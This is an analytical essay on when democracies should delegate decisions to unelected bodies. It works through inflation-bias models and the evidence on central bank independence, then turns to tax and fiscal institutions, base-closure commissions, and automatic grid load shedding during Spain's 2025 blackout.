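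In Alesina and Tabellini's model, lobbies can influence politicians legally through campaign contributions, but can influence officials only with bribes. A lobby will bribe an official if it gains more than it costs to make the official neglect the public's business, including the expected fine. Officials are therefore safer than politicians when courts are effective and a small, rich group wants something the public does not. Alesina and Tabellini give the regulation of electricity and other utilities as an example. Officials lose this advantage where courts are weak, and even where courts are good, a company can offer a regulator a well-paid job later, which may work as well as a bribe.

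The results on distribution are the most awkward for Tucker. Alesina and Tabellini imagine three voters who share a cake whose size depends on the policymaker's ability and effort. A politician needs only two votes, so he splits the cake equally between two voters and gives the third nothing. If an average cake is worth 90 and voters have no idea whom a challenger would favour, each expects 30 from the challenger. The incumbent can match this for his two supporters with a cake worth only 60, so he can work less and still be more likely than not to win.

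An official who has to share the cake equally gives each of the three groups a third, and people still judge him by the cake's size. Voters who do not know which group they will be in would prefer this official. But if the official divides the cake arbitrarily, voters who dislike risk may prefer the politician, who has to please two of the three groups. The 2005 draft treated the arbitrary official as the more realistic case. By 2007 Alesina and Tabellini were more hopeful, and they cited India. A non-political Finance Commission there distributes revenue among the states by criteria such as relative poverty, while a second commission that includes politicians makes similar transfers. Stuti Khemani found that the non-political commission's transfers were more consistent with the stated aims of fairness.

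Tucker's criterion still holds, because it requires that the delegate have no big distributional choices *left* to make. If elected politicians have already decided that poorer states should receive more, a commission can apply the formula. If they have only told the commission to be fair, they have delegated the political choice as well as the calculation.

### What politicians choose to hand over

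Existing delegations are poor evidence of what governments ought to delegate. In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2005) model an ambitious politician, rather than a disinterested planner, assigning the tasks. Voters in the model do not punish a bad choice, because they expect the challenger to make the same one once in office. As long as voters do not mind risk, the incumbent has an even chance of re-election whatever he delegates, so he hands over tasks that take a lot of effort and keeps those that benefit him.

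The politician always keeps tasks that involve distribution, instead of having an even chance of delegating them, because they help him build a winning coalition. He also tends to keep policies over which rival lobbies compete, such as trade, because each side may contribute to his campaign. He has less reason to keep a policy if one dominant lobby could take nearly all the gains.

When voters dislike risk, politicians are tempted to delegate risky tasks, because voters punish bad luck more than they reward good luck and an independent official can take the blame. The temptation is limited because a politician left with only safe tasks has to work harder, as voters can see exactly how well he does them.

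The model is deliberately cynical and leaves out ministers who care about policy. It still provides a useful test, which is whether the minister would have delegated the decision if success had been certain. If not, avoiding blame may explain the delegation better than any of Tucker's criteria. Similarly, politicians' refusal to delegate tax decisions does not prove that those decisions are unsuitable for delegation, because politicians would want to keep them either way.

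### What counts as a contested choice

A political choice is contested if people would still disagree about it after accepting the same forecast, as they did over closing the water supply. People who agree on the cost of a pollution limit can still disagree about goals, such as whether cleaner air is worth that cost. They can also disagree about rights, such as whether the state may confine healthy people to their homes, or about who gains and who loses, such as which district should lose its electricity first. A disagreement between engineers over whether a relay will react in time does not make a choice contested in this sense, because a test would settle it.

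A decision is contested if a substantial part of the public disputes who should lose from it. A decision can have losers without being contested. For example, when the state stops a factory from poisoning a river, the owner loses, but hardly anyone thinks the factory should be free to continue. Whether a decision is contested depends on the population and the time, so it can change even if the decision stays the same.

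In The Regulatory Review, Tucker grants that only politics can determine what counts as political. This seems to be a serious problem for the criteria, because an official who calls interest rates "technical" may already have taken a side. If delegation requires agreement, whoever controls the agenda can also help make an issue look settled by hiding objections. The criteria are still useful, but an expert body cannot use them to certify that its own powers are uncontroversial. Elected legislators have to decide that, in a debate that gives likely losers a chance to object.

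The history of money in the United States shows that an issue once fought over in elections can later be delegated. In the 1896 presidential election the Democrat, William Jennings Bryan, campaigned to let people have unlimited amounts of silver, as well as gold, made into coins. This would have raised prices and made debts easier to repay, and many indebted farmers supported it. William McKinley defended gold and won. The American Interest notes that Congress fought over what should count as money throughout the late nineteenth century. Today no major party campaigns to bring back silver, and an unelected committee sets American interest rates.

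Economists know more about money than they did in 1896, but that is probably only part of the reason people stopped fighting over the monetary system. Another reason may be that governments found an arrangement most people could accept. Tucker doubts that a democracy in which all adults can vote would tolerate the swings in output and employment that a gold standard brings.

The case for delegating a decision can also weaken. In 2017 the economist Larry Summers told Tucker that central bank independence might no longer be justified in its existing form. His reasons were that inflation was by then too low rather than too high, and that central banks had become more involved in allocating credit and in matters close to government finance. British inflation is now well above target, so the first reason has lost its force, but the second still applies. Voters had also noticed the wider role.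 After the 2008 crisis, Congressman Ron Paul gathered 320 co-sponsors for a bill to audit the Federal Reserve, and The American Interest describes how the campaign continued even after Congress had ordered an audit.

Settled public preferences are not enough on their own to justify delegating a decision. The public may even be quiet about an issue because it has been delegated, since candidates seldom argue over things they would not control. Tucker gives some weight to the test of time, an idea from the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke that institutions gain legitimacy by lasting. But survival is good evidence of consent only if people had a realistic chance to end the arrangement. A stronger justification combines reasons that hold even when someone objects with a legislature that can take the power back. One such reason is that delegation can keep a promise that politicians could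 not keep themselves. An arrangement that passed these tests in 1998 might fail them today, so legislators have to repeat them.

### Reversibility and available time

Neither Tucker's seven criteria nor Alesina and Tabellini's models include whether anyone can undo the decision or how long there is to make it. Both factors matter a great deal in a power cut or an epidemic.

The closest support for adding them is in Tucker's rules for emergencies, which Money and Banking also reprints. An agency should try to consult elected leaders before it uses its legal powers in a way nobody had imagined, and only elected politicians should extend those powers. Tucker thinks the European Central Bank should have consulted them first. But the rules work only if there is time for a conversation, and they cover how an existing agency should behave, not whether a legislature should delegate.

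Available time should be a separate test because it undermines Tucker's argument about expertise. An expert can advise a minister only if the minister has time to listen, so the need for speed can justify delegation even if there is no promise to keep. Before an urgent decision arises, the principal still has to make any choice about who should bear the loss and include it in the instructions or settings.

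The power to override a delegate is more useful when mistakes can be undone. If the principal can undo a mistake next month, it can let the delegate act, watch the results and step in later. But undoing a decision in law does not necessarily undo its effects. A central bank can lower interest rates at its next meeting, but this will not revive a business that has closed. A legislature has most reason to keep a decision for itself when nobody can undo it and there is enough time to debate it.

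### Eight decisions compared

In the table, "yes" always counts in favour of delegation. The scores are judgments, and circumstances could change several of them.

| Decision | Clear, monitorable goal | Settled preferences | Problem of keeping promises | No big value or distributional choice | Reversible | Too little time to ask the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
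| Grid frequency control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order of power cuts | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Border testing for infection | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Lockdown | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Vaccine priority | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Income tax rates | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Abortion law | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |

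Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because the tests cover different reasons to delegate. Grid frequency control, which means keeping supply and demand in balance from second to second, is the clearest case for delegation in the table, but it would fail a strict reading of Tucker's list because it involves no promise that a politician is tempted to break. The reason to let someone or something else decide is lack of time. Parliament could find time to vote on interest rates every few weeks, so the case for delegating them depends on politicians being unable to keep their own promises about inflation.

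The order in which districts lose power can be decided over months and years in advance, even though disconnecting them takes seconds. Most people would agree to protect hospitals, but would disagree about whether to spare factories before homes or share the cuts equally. If a legislature or an accountable minister settles that question, engineers can turn the answer into a list and relays can carry it out. A minister might be tempted to spare a marginal constituency on the day of the cuts, which is a reason to fix the list early.

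Decisions about vaccine priority can also be split into choosing an aim and ranking people to meet it. The oldest people may come first if the aim is to prevent as many deaths as possible, whereas nurses may come first if it is to keep hospitals open. The choice between these aims is political and contested, but once somebody has made it, experts can do much of the ranking. They can change the order as evidence arrives, but they cannot reassign doses already given.

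Suppose a government has already decided to test a fixed number of travellers arriving at the border each day and wants to find as many infections as possible. A delegate can choose whom to test, see the results and adjust the choice the next day. Border testing gets a "partly" under distribution because it burdens travellers from places that the delegate selects often. Politicians have little reason to break a promise here, so the delegate needs skill and speed more than insulation from politics, and a minister can still have the power to easily override the delegate's choices.

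A lockdown decision scores "partly" on time because a delay of days can lead to more deaths, but a cabinet can meet within hours. That is a reason to prepare the options and agree in advance on what evidence would trigger a meeting. People would still disagree about how much schooling, income and freedom to give up for fewer deaths, and no mandate written so far specifies a trade-off that most people accept.

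## Economic management: why interest rates were delegated and taxes were not

Most rich democracies let an unelected committee set interest rates but leave taxes and public spending to elected politicians, even though politicians may be tempted to misuse any of these powers before an election. The usual argument for this difference starts with a theory of why politicians who control interest rates produce too much inflation, even if they are competent and want what the public wants.

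### Why a promise of low inflation is hard to keep

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate the difficulty with a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But people expect that once houses are there, dams and levees will be worth their cost and the government will pay for them, so they build. The government makes the best available choice at each stage, yet it ends up paying to protect houses it did not want built. A law against building on the flood plain would have prevented both the houses and the expense.

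Inflation raises a similar problem. Employers and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and produce more. A government that controls monetary policy would like the extra output, and the public knows this. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, make the argument in terms of unemployment, but it is easier to follow in terms of output.

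Let *π* be inflation, *π*<sup>e</sup> the inflation people expected, and *y* the gap between output and its normal level, all in per cent. Surprise inflation raises output one for one:

*y* = *π* − *π*<sup>e</sup>.

The policymaker would like zero inflation and output *k* per cent above normal, and tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

*L* = *π*² + *λ*(*y* − *k*)².

Here *λ* is the weight on output compared with inflation. Wanting more than normal output is not foolish, because, as Barro and Gordon explain, income taxes and unemployment benefits tend to keep employment below its efficient level. The policymaker cannot change what people already expect, so the best choice is

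*π* = *λ*(*π*<sup>e</sup> + *k*)/(1 + *λ*).

Suppose that *λ* is 0.5 and *k* is 4. If the public believes a promise of zero inflation, the policymaker does better by breaking it. Inflation of 1.3% produces 1.3% more output and reduces the loss from 8 to 5.3. But the public can do this calculation too. If people expect 1.3%, the policymaker's best choice rises to 1.8%, and expectations and choices keep rising until they match. Setting *π* equal to *π*<sup>e</sup> gives

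*π* = *λk*,

which is 2% in this example. Nobody is surprised, so output stays at its normal level. The loss is 12, compared with 8 if the public could have relied on the promise. Economists call the extra 2 points of inflation the *inflation bias*. A policymaker who suddenly delivered zero inflation to a public expecting 2% would push output 2% below normal and raise the loss to 18.

How much this matters depends on how harmful inflation is, and Barro and Gordon admitted that economists could not convincingly explain why it would be very harmful. Their main model also leaves out the possibility that a policymaker who expects to stay in office will keep inflation low to protect their reputation.

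Alan Blinder, vice chair of the US Federal Reserve from 1994 to 1996, had a more basic objection. He later wrote that he never felt this temptation there, because central bankers know that pushing unemployment below its normal level causes inflation and therefore don't try. In the model, *k* is then zero and the bias disappears. But Blinder was describing officials who did not face voters, and a president with an election a year away may well have a larger *k*.

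### Rogoff's remedy and its price

Kydland and Prescott proposed a binding rule, and later economists proposed formulas for interest rates, such as the Taylor rule. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, instead proposed leaving the decision to a person with different priorities from the public's. Inflation settles at *λk*, so a society can reduce it by appointing a central banker with a smaller *λ*, who cares less about output than the public does. A banker whose *λ* is 0.2 would reduce the bias from 2 points to 0.8.

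The disadvantage appears when something unexpected, such as a jump in the price of oil, reduces output. Suppose this *supply shock* lowers output by *s* per cent after people have formed their expectations. The central banker can offset part of the loss by allowing some extra inflation. In the model, inflation rises by *λs*/(1 + *λ*) and output ends up *s*/(1 + *λ*) below normal, so a banker with a smaller *λ* allows a deeper slump. The table shows the results for a 3% shock.

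| Central banker's weight on output (*λ*) | Inflation with no shock | Inflation after the shock | Output after the shock | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the same as society's | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% below normal | 15.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.5% below normal | 12.0 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 3.0% below normal | 12.5 |

The last column uses society's weight of 0.5 throughout and assumes that good and bad shocks of 3% are equally likely. Society does better with either stricter banker than with one who shares its preferences, but the banker who cares only about inflation is not the best choice. Rogoff showed that, in general, the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

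### Do independent central banks produce lower inflation?

The best-known evidence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which scored the legal independence of central banks in sixteen OECD countries from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with economic results for 1955 to 1988. New Zealand, with a score of 1, had average inflation of 7.6%, while Germany, with a score of 4, had 3.0%. Alesina and Summers describe the negative correlation between independence and inflation across the sixteen countries as almost perfect. They found no clear relationship between independence and the level or variability of growth or unemployment.

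The inflation bias model predicts lower inflation with no loss of output. Rogoff's model also predicts that strict central bankers make output more variable, but the sixteen countries showed no sign of that.

Later researchers had far more data. Romelli's *Trends in central bank independence* (2024) scores how independent the laws of 155 countries made their central banks from 1923 to 2023, on a scale from 0 to 1. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli used the scores from 1972 onwards in *Long run inflation* (2025). The average score rose from 0.49 in the 1970s to 0.69 in 2018–2023. They estimate that moving from the least independent quarter of central banks to the most independent quarter eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.3 points in developing ones. The effect takes time, probably because people wait to see whether a government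 will respect the new law. In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque also found that larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect on excess money growth (growth in the money supply beyond growth in real output), and that reforms had more effect in democracies.

None of this proves that independence causes low inflation. Alesina and Summers themselves raised the possibility that hyperinflation had made Germans both averse to inflation and keen on an independent central bank. That aversion might have kept inflation low even without a law making the bank independent. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly argues that such studies may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation and missed the ultimate one. It also questions how researchers turn legal clauses into numbers,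 and why they mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates.

The timing of reforms can also mislead. Romelli (2021) found that countries tend to make their central banks more independent after periods of high inflation. Exceptionally high inflation usually falls at some point, so a reform passed at the peak can look effective even if it did nothing. Athanasopoulos and colleagues try to address this with instrumental variables, which isolate reforms that happened for reasons unrelated to inflation. This works only if those reasons affect inflation solely through the reforms.

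Stracca's *The Great Moderation at 40*, which covers 37 advanced economies during the decades of mostly low and stable inflation before 2022, is less favourable to independence. Central banks did better where a country's institutions were better overall, but independence itself had no significant effect. This may be partly because most of these countries' central banks were already fairly independent, leaving little difference to measure. It is also possible that a country with honest courts and competent ministries would control inflation under several different arrangements.

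Following one country over time avoids some of these problems. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, searched the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton only 6. A call is not proof of pressure, since a president may only want advice. Drechsel therefore built his analysis around late 1971, when Nixon wanted looser monetary policy before the 1972 election and spoke to the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of two successive quarters.

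In a statistical model of the US economy, Drechsel defined a political pressure shock as one that increases these contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices. He also required such a shock to be the main cause of the jump in contacts in late 1971. He estimates that ten extra contacts in a quarter lower interest rates by about one percentage point and leave prices about 4% higher after several years. Half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over a decade. He found little sign that output rises. Prices rise at first partly because the definition requires it, so the findings are the size and duration of the rise and the lack of a clear gain in output. The results are similar when Drechsel adds Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

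Drechsel's study is probably the best evidence that independence matters. It concerns independence in practice more than in law, since the Fed had much the same legal protection under Nixon as under Clinton. Drechsel also found that political pressure raised inflation expectations more than an ordinary cut in interest rates did. He suggests this is because the public can see the president pressuring the Fed and so expects more inflation.

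Such pressure is fairly common. Jung and colleagues cite Carola Binder's finding that about 10% of 118 central banks faced it in an average year. In January 2026, US authorities announced an investigation of the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell. Warwick Business School's *Why central bank independence matters* reports that many people saw this as part of a plan to replace him with someone more willing to cut interest rates. It adds that the nomination of Kevin Warsh, an experienced central banker, seemed to ease concerns. President Trump had also tried to remove a Fed governor, which led to the court case *Trump v. Cook*. If Drechsel's estimates apply to these events, any effect on prices will take years to appear in full.

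### Inflation after 2021

Inflation rose almost everywhere after the pandemic, and rose further when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 pushed up energy and food prices. Imam and Poghosyan (2025), in *Navigating the 2022 Inflation Surge*, compared 33 countries whose central banks had formal inflation targets with 37 countries without them. The countries with targets did no better, and average inflation peaked at roughly 9% in both groups.

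From 2019 to early 2022, countries whose laws gave central banks above-average independence had lower and more stable inflation than the others. Surprisingly, their inflation rose more sharply after the shock. By the last quarter of 2022 the gap had reached 2.2 percentage points, measured against each country's own average, and it closed only in late 2023.

Rogoff's model predicts the opposite, since a strict central banker should allow less inflation after a supply shock. Imam and Poghosyan suggest that independent central banks may have relied too much on their good reputations. If people trust a central bank to bring inflation back down, it can wait for a temporary rise in prices to pass, and some banks may have waited too long. Alternatively, the war may have hurt these countries more. Imam and Poghosyan control for permanent differences between countries, but not for how much each country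 suffered when gas became scarce in 2022.

Rogoff (2024) blames a lack of independence instead. He argues that political polarisation and heavy government debts have left most central banks less independent than people believe, and he expected a higher risk of another inflationary surge within five to seven years. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, takes a more favourable view in *Strengthen Central Bank Independence to Protect the World Economy* (2024). She credits independent central banks with steering effectively through the pandemic and calls independence critical to winning the fight against inflation.

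The fall in inflation is not conclusive evidence that central bank independence worked, because energy prices also fell and inflation came down in countries with less independent central banks too. The inflation bias, *λk*, and most of the evidence for independence concern average inflation over many years. A legislature can reasonably delegate interest rates to reduce that average, but it should not expect an independent central bank to keep inflation low when the price of gas suddenly multiplies.

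### Choosing the goal and choosing the instrument

Economists distinguish between *goal independence*, the freedom to decide what monetary policy should achieve, and *instrument independence*, the freedom to set interest rates as the central bank thinks best. The Bank of England has only instrument independence, because the Treasury sets its inflation target. Congress requires the Fed to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, but the Fed decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation. The European Central Bank also chose its own numerical definition of price stability.

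The theory makes a stronger case for delegating the instrument than for delegating the goal. In Barro and Gordon's model, the policymaker already has the right goal, and the problem is its freedom to surprise people. A government that publicly raised its target from 2% to 4% before an election would gain little, because unions and employers would allow for the new target in the next wage agreement. Politicians can therefore keep control of the target if they announce it openly and rarely change it. Research cited by Jung and colleagues also links low inflation more closely to freedom over the instrument than to other kinds of autonomy.

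A target still leaves the central bank some discretion. In the table above, two bankers who both wanted zero inflation allowed different slumps after the same shock, one of 2% of output and the other of 2.5%, only because they differed in how much they cared about output. The larger slump means more lost jobs. Rogoff's remedy depends on appointing a banker who cares less about output than the public does. Alesina and Summers explain that a typical voter would choose a central banker who is stricter about inflation than the voter is, but would later want to dismiss that person for being too strict. The banker therefore needs protection from dismissal. This protection puts the voter's earlier judgment above the later one, which is easier to defend if the legislature has openly debated how quickly inflation should return to the target.

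### Bond purchases and Dietsch's objection

The case for delegation was easier to make when central banks did little more than set a short-term interest rate. After the financial crisis of 2008, rates in several countries were close to zero and could hardly go lower, so central banks turned to *quantitative easing*, creating money to buy bonds. This raises the prices of bonds, and usually of shares and houses too, so people who already own them gain most. The Bank of England reported in 2012 that the richest 5% of British households held about 40% of households' financial assets outside pension funds.

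The philosopher Peter Dietsch objected on this basis in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, a letter in the American Political Science Review in 2020. People usually defend independent agencies on the understanding that elected politicians decide who gets what. Dietsch argues that central banks no longer fit this defence, because their policies now have large distributional effects. He does not think ending their independence would be better, because politicians would again be tempted to create inflation, and bond purchases would make bondholders richer no matter who ordered them.

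Central bankers have replied that people exaggerate these effects and ignore what would have happened otherwise. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chair from 2006 to 2014, argued in 2015 that monetary policy has only modest and temporary effects on inequality, and that easier money also creates jobs, which matter most to people without much wealth. In a 2018 Bank of England working paper, Philip Bunn, Alice Pugh and Chris Yeates estimated that low interest rates and bond purchases had changed the usual measures of British inequality very little. Households gained by similar percentages, but the rich gained much more in cash.

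That last result can support either side. A 10% gain is worth 100,000 to a household with a million and 1,000 to a household with ten thousand. Anyone who judges fairness by proportions can call the policy neutral, while anyone who looks at what the money can buy will disagree. The estimates also compare the central bank's policy with doing nothing, so they do not show whether some other policy would have protected as many jobs and spread the gains more evenly. One alternative is a temporary tax cut for people on low incomes, which a government can choose but a central bank cannot.

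Tucker's criteria rule out delegating big distributional choices, but distributional side effects are not quite the same as choices. A central bank that raises interest rates can't spare one group of borrowers, but it has more choice over which bonds to buy. In 2021 the Bank of England began to favour companies with better climate records when it bought corporate bonds, after the Chancellor had added the move to a low-carbon economy to its remit. Elected politicians had approved the aim, which is a reasonable arrangement for any choice of this kind. This doesn't fully answer Dietsch's objection, because even a central bank that buys only government bonds changes the distribution of wealth, and a legislature has to decide whether to offset this through taxes.

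### Why the same argument did not move taxes

Politicians have trouble keeping promises about taxes as well. Suppose a company can build a factory for 100 that will earn 130, and the government promises to take only 10 in tax. Once the factory exists, the government could take 60 and the company would still run it, since keeping 70 is better than closing. If the company expects this, it will not build. Kydland and Prescott found a similar problem with tax credits for investment. The effect of a credit today depends on the credits that firms expect later, and the policy that was best at the start was no longer the best one later on. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* uses tax policy as one of its three main economic examples, alongside monetary policy and bank regulation.

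The trouble with promises therefore cannot explain why legislatures delegated only interest rates. A better explanation is that people agree more about inflation than about taxes, and both models leave out such disagreement. Kydland and Prescott assume that society has an agreed objective, and Barro and Gordon leave out differences of opinion about how bad inflation is relative to unemployment. Most people can accept this simplification for inflation, because hardly anyone wants prices to rise by 10% a year, but for taxes it omits the main question, which is who should pay.

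A central bank sets one main interest rate, which applies to the whole country, whereas a tax law contains hundreds of rates, exemptions and reliefs. Many of these benefit a group that knows exactly what it would lose if they were removed. Outsiders also could not judge a tax authority by a single published figure, as they can judge a central bank by the inflation rate.

### Blinder's tax authority

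Blinder thought this contrast was overdone. In *Is Government Too Political?*, a 1997 Foreign Affairs article, he pointed out that the usual reasons for an independent Fed also apply to tax policy: the subject is technical, results take years to appear, and politicians are tempted by quick gains. He suggested that elected politicians could settle the broad questions, such as how much revenue to raise and how to share the burden between rich and poor, while an independent body of experts designed the tax code.

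The proposal separates goals from instruments, but this is harder to do for taxes than for interest rates. Suppose half of all households with an income of 40,000 own their homes and half rent. One tax code charges each household 6,000. Another gives relief on mortgage interest, so owners pay 5,000 and tenants pay 7,000. Both codes raise the same revenue from the same income group, so experts could not choose between them using only instructions about revenue and progressivity. Congress would also have to specify how to treat owners and tenants, families and single people, farmers and pensioners, and other groups, and would end up writing much of the code itself.

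Experts could still do much of the work on tax policy. For example, once Congress had set a tax rate on multinational companies' profits, an independent body could write rules to stop the companies from moving those profits abroad on paper. Delegation reaches its limit when a technical detail determines which of two similar taxpayers pays more. Congress did not adopt Blinder's plan. Alesina and Tabellini's work suggests that politicians would probably have wanted to keep control of tax policy even if the plan had been flawless.

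### Fiscal councils and Chile's expert panels

Many countries have delegated a much smaller part of the budget process to a *fiscal council*, an independent public body that forecasts or checks the government's finances without deciding taxes or spending. The Congressional Budget Office has done this work in the United States since the 1970s. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, founded in 2010, forecasts the economy and the public finances and judges whether the government is likely to meet its own targets. The law forbids it to consider the effects of alternative policies.

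A fiscal council's formal role is only to inform, but it can have considerable real power. In September 2022 the government of Liz Truss announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility. Government bond prices fell so fast that the Bank of England had to step in to protect pension funds, and ministers abandoned most of the cuts within weeks. The missing forecast was only one reason for the fall, but Parliament passed a law in 2024 to ensure that the Office assesses any very large tax or spending measures. The government still decides on these measures, but it can't easily hide their expected cost.

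Some economists want to delegate part of fiscal policy too. Charles Wyplosz proposed in 2005 that an independent committee should set the size of the yearly deficit and leave politicians to decide taxes and spending within it. That would help stop governments from borrowing to win elections. But the deficit also determines how much today's taxpayers leave for later ones to pay, so setting it is hard to treat as a purely technical decision.

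Chile's approach falls between forecasting and deciding. The country's state-owned mining company earns large sums from copper, whose price is volatile, and a government that spends everything in a boom has to make cuts in a slump. Since 2001, governments have based spending on *structural* revenue, an estimate of what the state would collect if the economy were on its long-run trend and copper were at its long-run price. If revenue is 60 in a boom but would be 50 at the long-run copper price, a government aiming for a structural surplus of 1 can spend 49 and must save 11.

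A finance minister who wanted to spend more could claim that a high copper price was permanent. Chile therefore asks one panel of outside experts to forecast the copper price and another to estimate the trend of the economy. The copper experts submit separate forecasts, and officials drop the highest and lowest and average the rest, so one expert can't easily shift the result. In a 2011 study of official forecasts in 33 countries, the economist Jeffrey Frankel found that they were too optimistic on average, especially during booms. He credited the panels with helping Chile avoid this bias.

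The panels have more power than a fiscal council because their numbers feed directly into the spending limit, but they do not set the surplus target or decide what the money is spent on. Governments lowered the target after 2007 and often missed it later, and public debt rose from about 4% of GDP in 2007 to around 40% by the mid-2020s. Some of that borrowing paid for the response to the global financial crisis and the pandemic, and many Chileans would defend it. Good estimates of the copper price could not prevent the rest, because elected politicians still decided how much to borrow.

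### Base closures and the Medicare payment board

The United States has twice tried to delegate decisions that impose losses on particular people, with very different results. By the late 1980s most members of Congress agreed that the country had too many military bases, but each fought to keep the bases in their own district. Congress therefore created independent commissions to draw up lists of closures. Under a 1990 law, the Defense Department proposes a list, using published criteria that give priority to military value. A commission then holds hearings and can change the list. The president must accept or reject the list as a whole. If the president accepts it, the closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against the entire list within 45 days.

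This works because Congress can't amend the list. A member can vote against the whole list and tell local voters so, but can't trade votes with a colleague to get a local base taken off it. Congress didn't block a list in any of the five rounds between 1988 and 2005. The commissions made distributional choices, since closing a base can badly damage the town around it. But Congress had already agreed on the goal and the criteria, the losses happened once, and each set of closures needed a new commission. The commissions could allocate losses only after elected politicians had decided to close bases, and Congress has refused to authorise another round since 2005, although the Defense Department has asked for one several times.

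Congress used a similar design in the 2010 health care law, which created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain the cost of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Whenever officials forecast that spending per patient would grow faster than a set limit, the board's fifteen members would have to propose savings. Despite the board's name, its proposals would take effect automatically unless Congress found equal savings elsewhere or the Senate waived that requirement by a three-fifths majority, so overriding the board would have been difficult.

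Congress tried to keep the contested choices for itself. The law prohibited the board from rationing care, raising premiums or reducing benefits, so its main option was to cut payments to doctors, drug companies and other suppliers. Opponents replied that doctors might stop treating Medicare patients if they were paid less, which would ration care indirectly. No president ever nominated a member. Spending grew slowly enough that the board would have had nothing to do, and Congress abolished it in February 2018.

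Nobody can know whether the board would have controlled costs, and part of the opposition came from Republicans who wanted to repeal the whole law. But the board also differed from the base closures in three important ways. It was permanent, so Congress would not have decided each time whether to impose losses. The closures were supported by a shared belief that the country had too many bases, while Americans disagreed about whether Medicare should spend less at all. And the people who might lose were patients in every district, who could not tell in advance which treatments would become harder to get.

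## Critical infrastructure: automatic action in seconds and the choice of who loses supply

Congress argued for years about whether a board should cut Medicare payments, but electricity grid operators may have only seconds to prevent a collapse, so nobody seriously proposes that they ask a politician first. When a grid is failing, someone must also decide whose power to cut and for how long, a slower decision that has more in common with setting taxes.

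### Why a grid cannot wait

Most large power stations contain heavy rotating machines that turn in step. In Europe they produce alternating current at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second, and in North America at 60. Grids store little electricity, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers use from moment to moment. If a power station fails, customers keep drawing the same power, and the missing energy comes from the motion of the remaining machines, which slow down, so the frequency falls.

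How fast it falls depends on the size of the shortfall and on how much energy the machines hold. Engineers describe the stored energy by the *inertia constant*, *H*, which is roughly the number of seconds for which the machines could supply the whole load from their motion alone. A shortfall equal to a fraction *d* of the load uses up *d*/*H* of the stored energy each second. The energy of a spinning machine depends on the square of its speed, so the speed falls only half as fast in percentage terms, by *d*/(2*H*) a second. Multiplying by the normal frequency, *f*<sub>0</sub>, gives the initial rate of fall in hertz per second:

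*d* × *f*<sub>0</sub> / (2*H*).

When a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds suddenly loses 5% of the power it needs, its frequency starts to fall by 0.05 × 50/8, or about 0.31 Hz a second. If nothing responds, it reaches 49 Hz in about 3.2 seconds. Many grids now have less time than this, because wind turbines and solar panels connect through electronics and usually add no inertia. Spain's inertia constant just before its blackout in April 2025 was 2.3 seconds, according to the Spanish government's investigation. With that constant, the same 5% shortfall would take the frequency to 49 Hz in 1.8 seconds.

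Low frequency can damage generators. Spanish generators must keep running indefinitely above 48.5 Hz and for half an hour between 47.5 and 48.5 Hz. Below 47.5 Hz they may disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortfall worse.

The frequency usually doesn't get that low. Power stations automatically raise their output within seconds, and slower reserves take over within minutes. Grid operators generally keep enough in reserve to cover the loss of the largest single generator, which in Spain produces 1,000 to 1,100 megawatts (MW). If much more than that fails at once, they may have to reduce demand.

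### Automatic load shedding

*Load shedding* means disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid. Relays do this automatically, as they did in Britain in August 2019. Each relay measures the frequency itself, so it needs no instruction from a control room. The table lists the steps in Spain and when the frequency passed each one on 28 April 2025.

| Frequency | What the relays disconnect | Time on 28 April 2025 |
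|---|---|---|
| 49.5 Hz | First group of hydroelectric pumps | 12:33:20.18 |
| 49.3 Hz | Second group of pumps | 12:33:20.50 |
| 49.0 Hz | First block of other demand | 12:33:20.60 |
| 48.8 Hz | Second block | 12:33:20.76 |
| 48.6 Hz | Third block | 12:33:21.00 |
| 48.4 Hz | Fourth block | 12:33:21.38 |
| 48.2 Hz | Fifth block | 12:33:21.82 |
| 48.0 Hz | Sixth and last block | 12:33:22.04 |

The steps prevent the relays from cutting off more customers than necessary. If the first block restores the balance, the frequency stops falling and the other customers keep their power. Cutting everyone off at 49 Hz would leave far too much generation and push the frequency too high.

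The pumps lose supply first because they move water uphill to generate electricity later, and hardly anyone notices if they stop for an hour. In 2025, consumers with interruptible supplies came next, according to the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC (2025). This order spares people who never agreed to lose their power, a value judgment that few would dispute.

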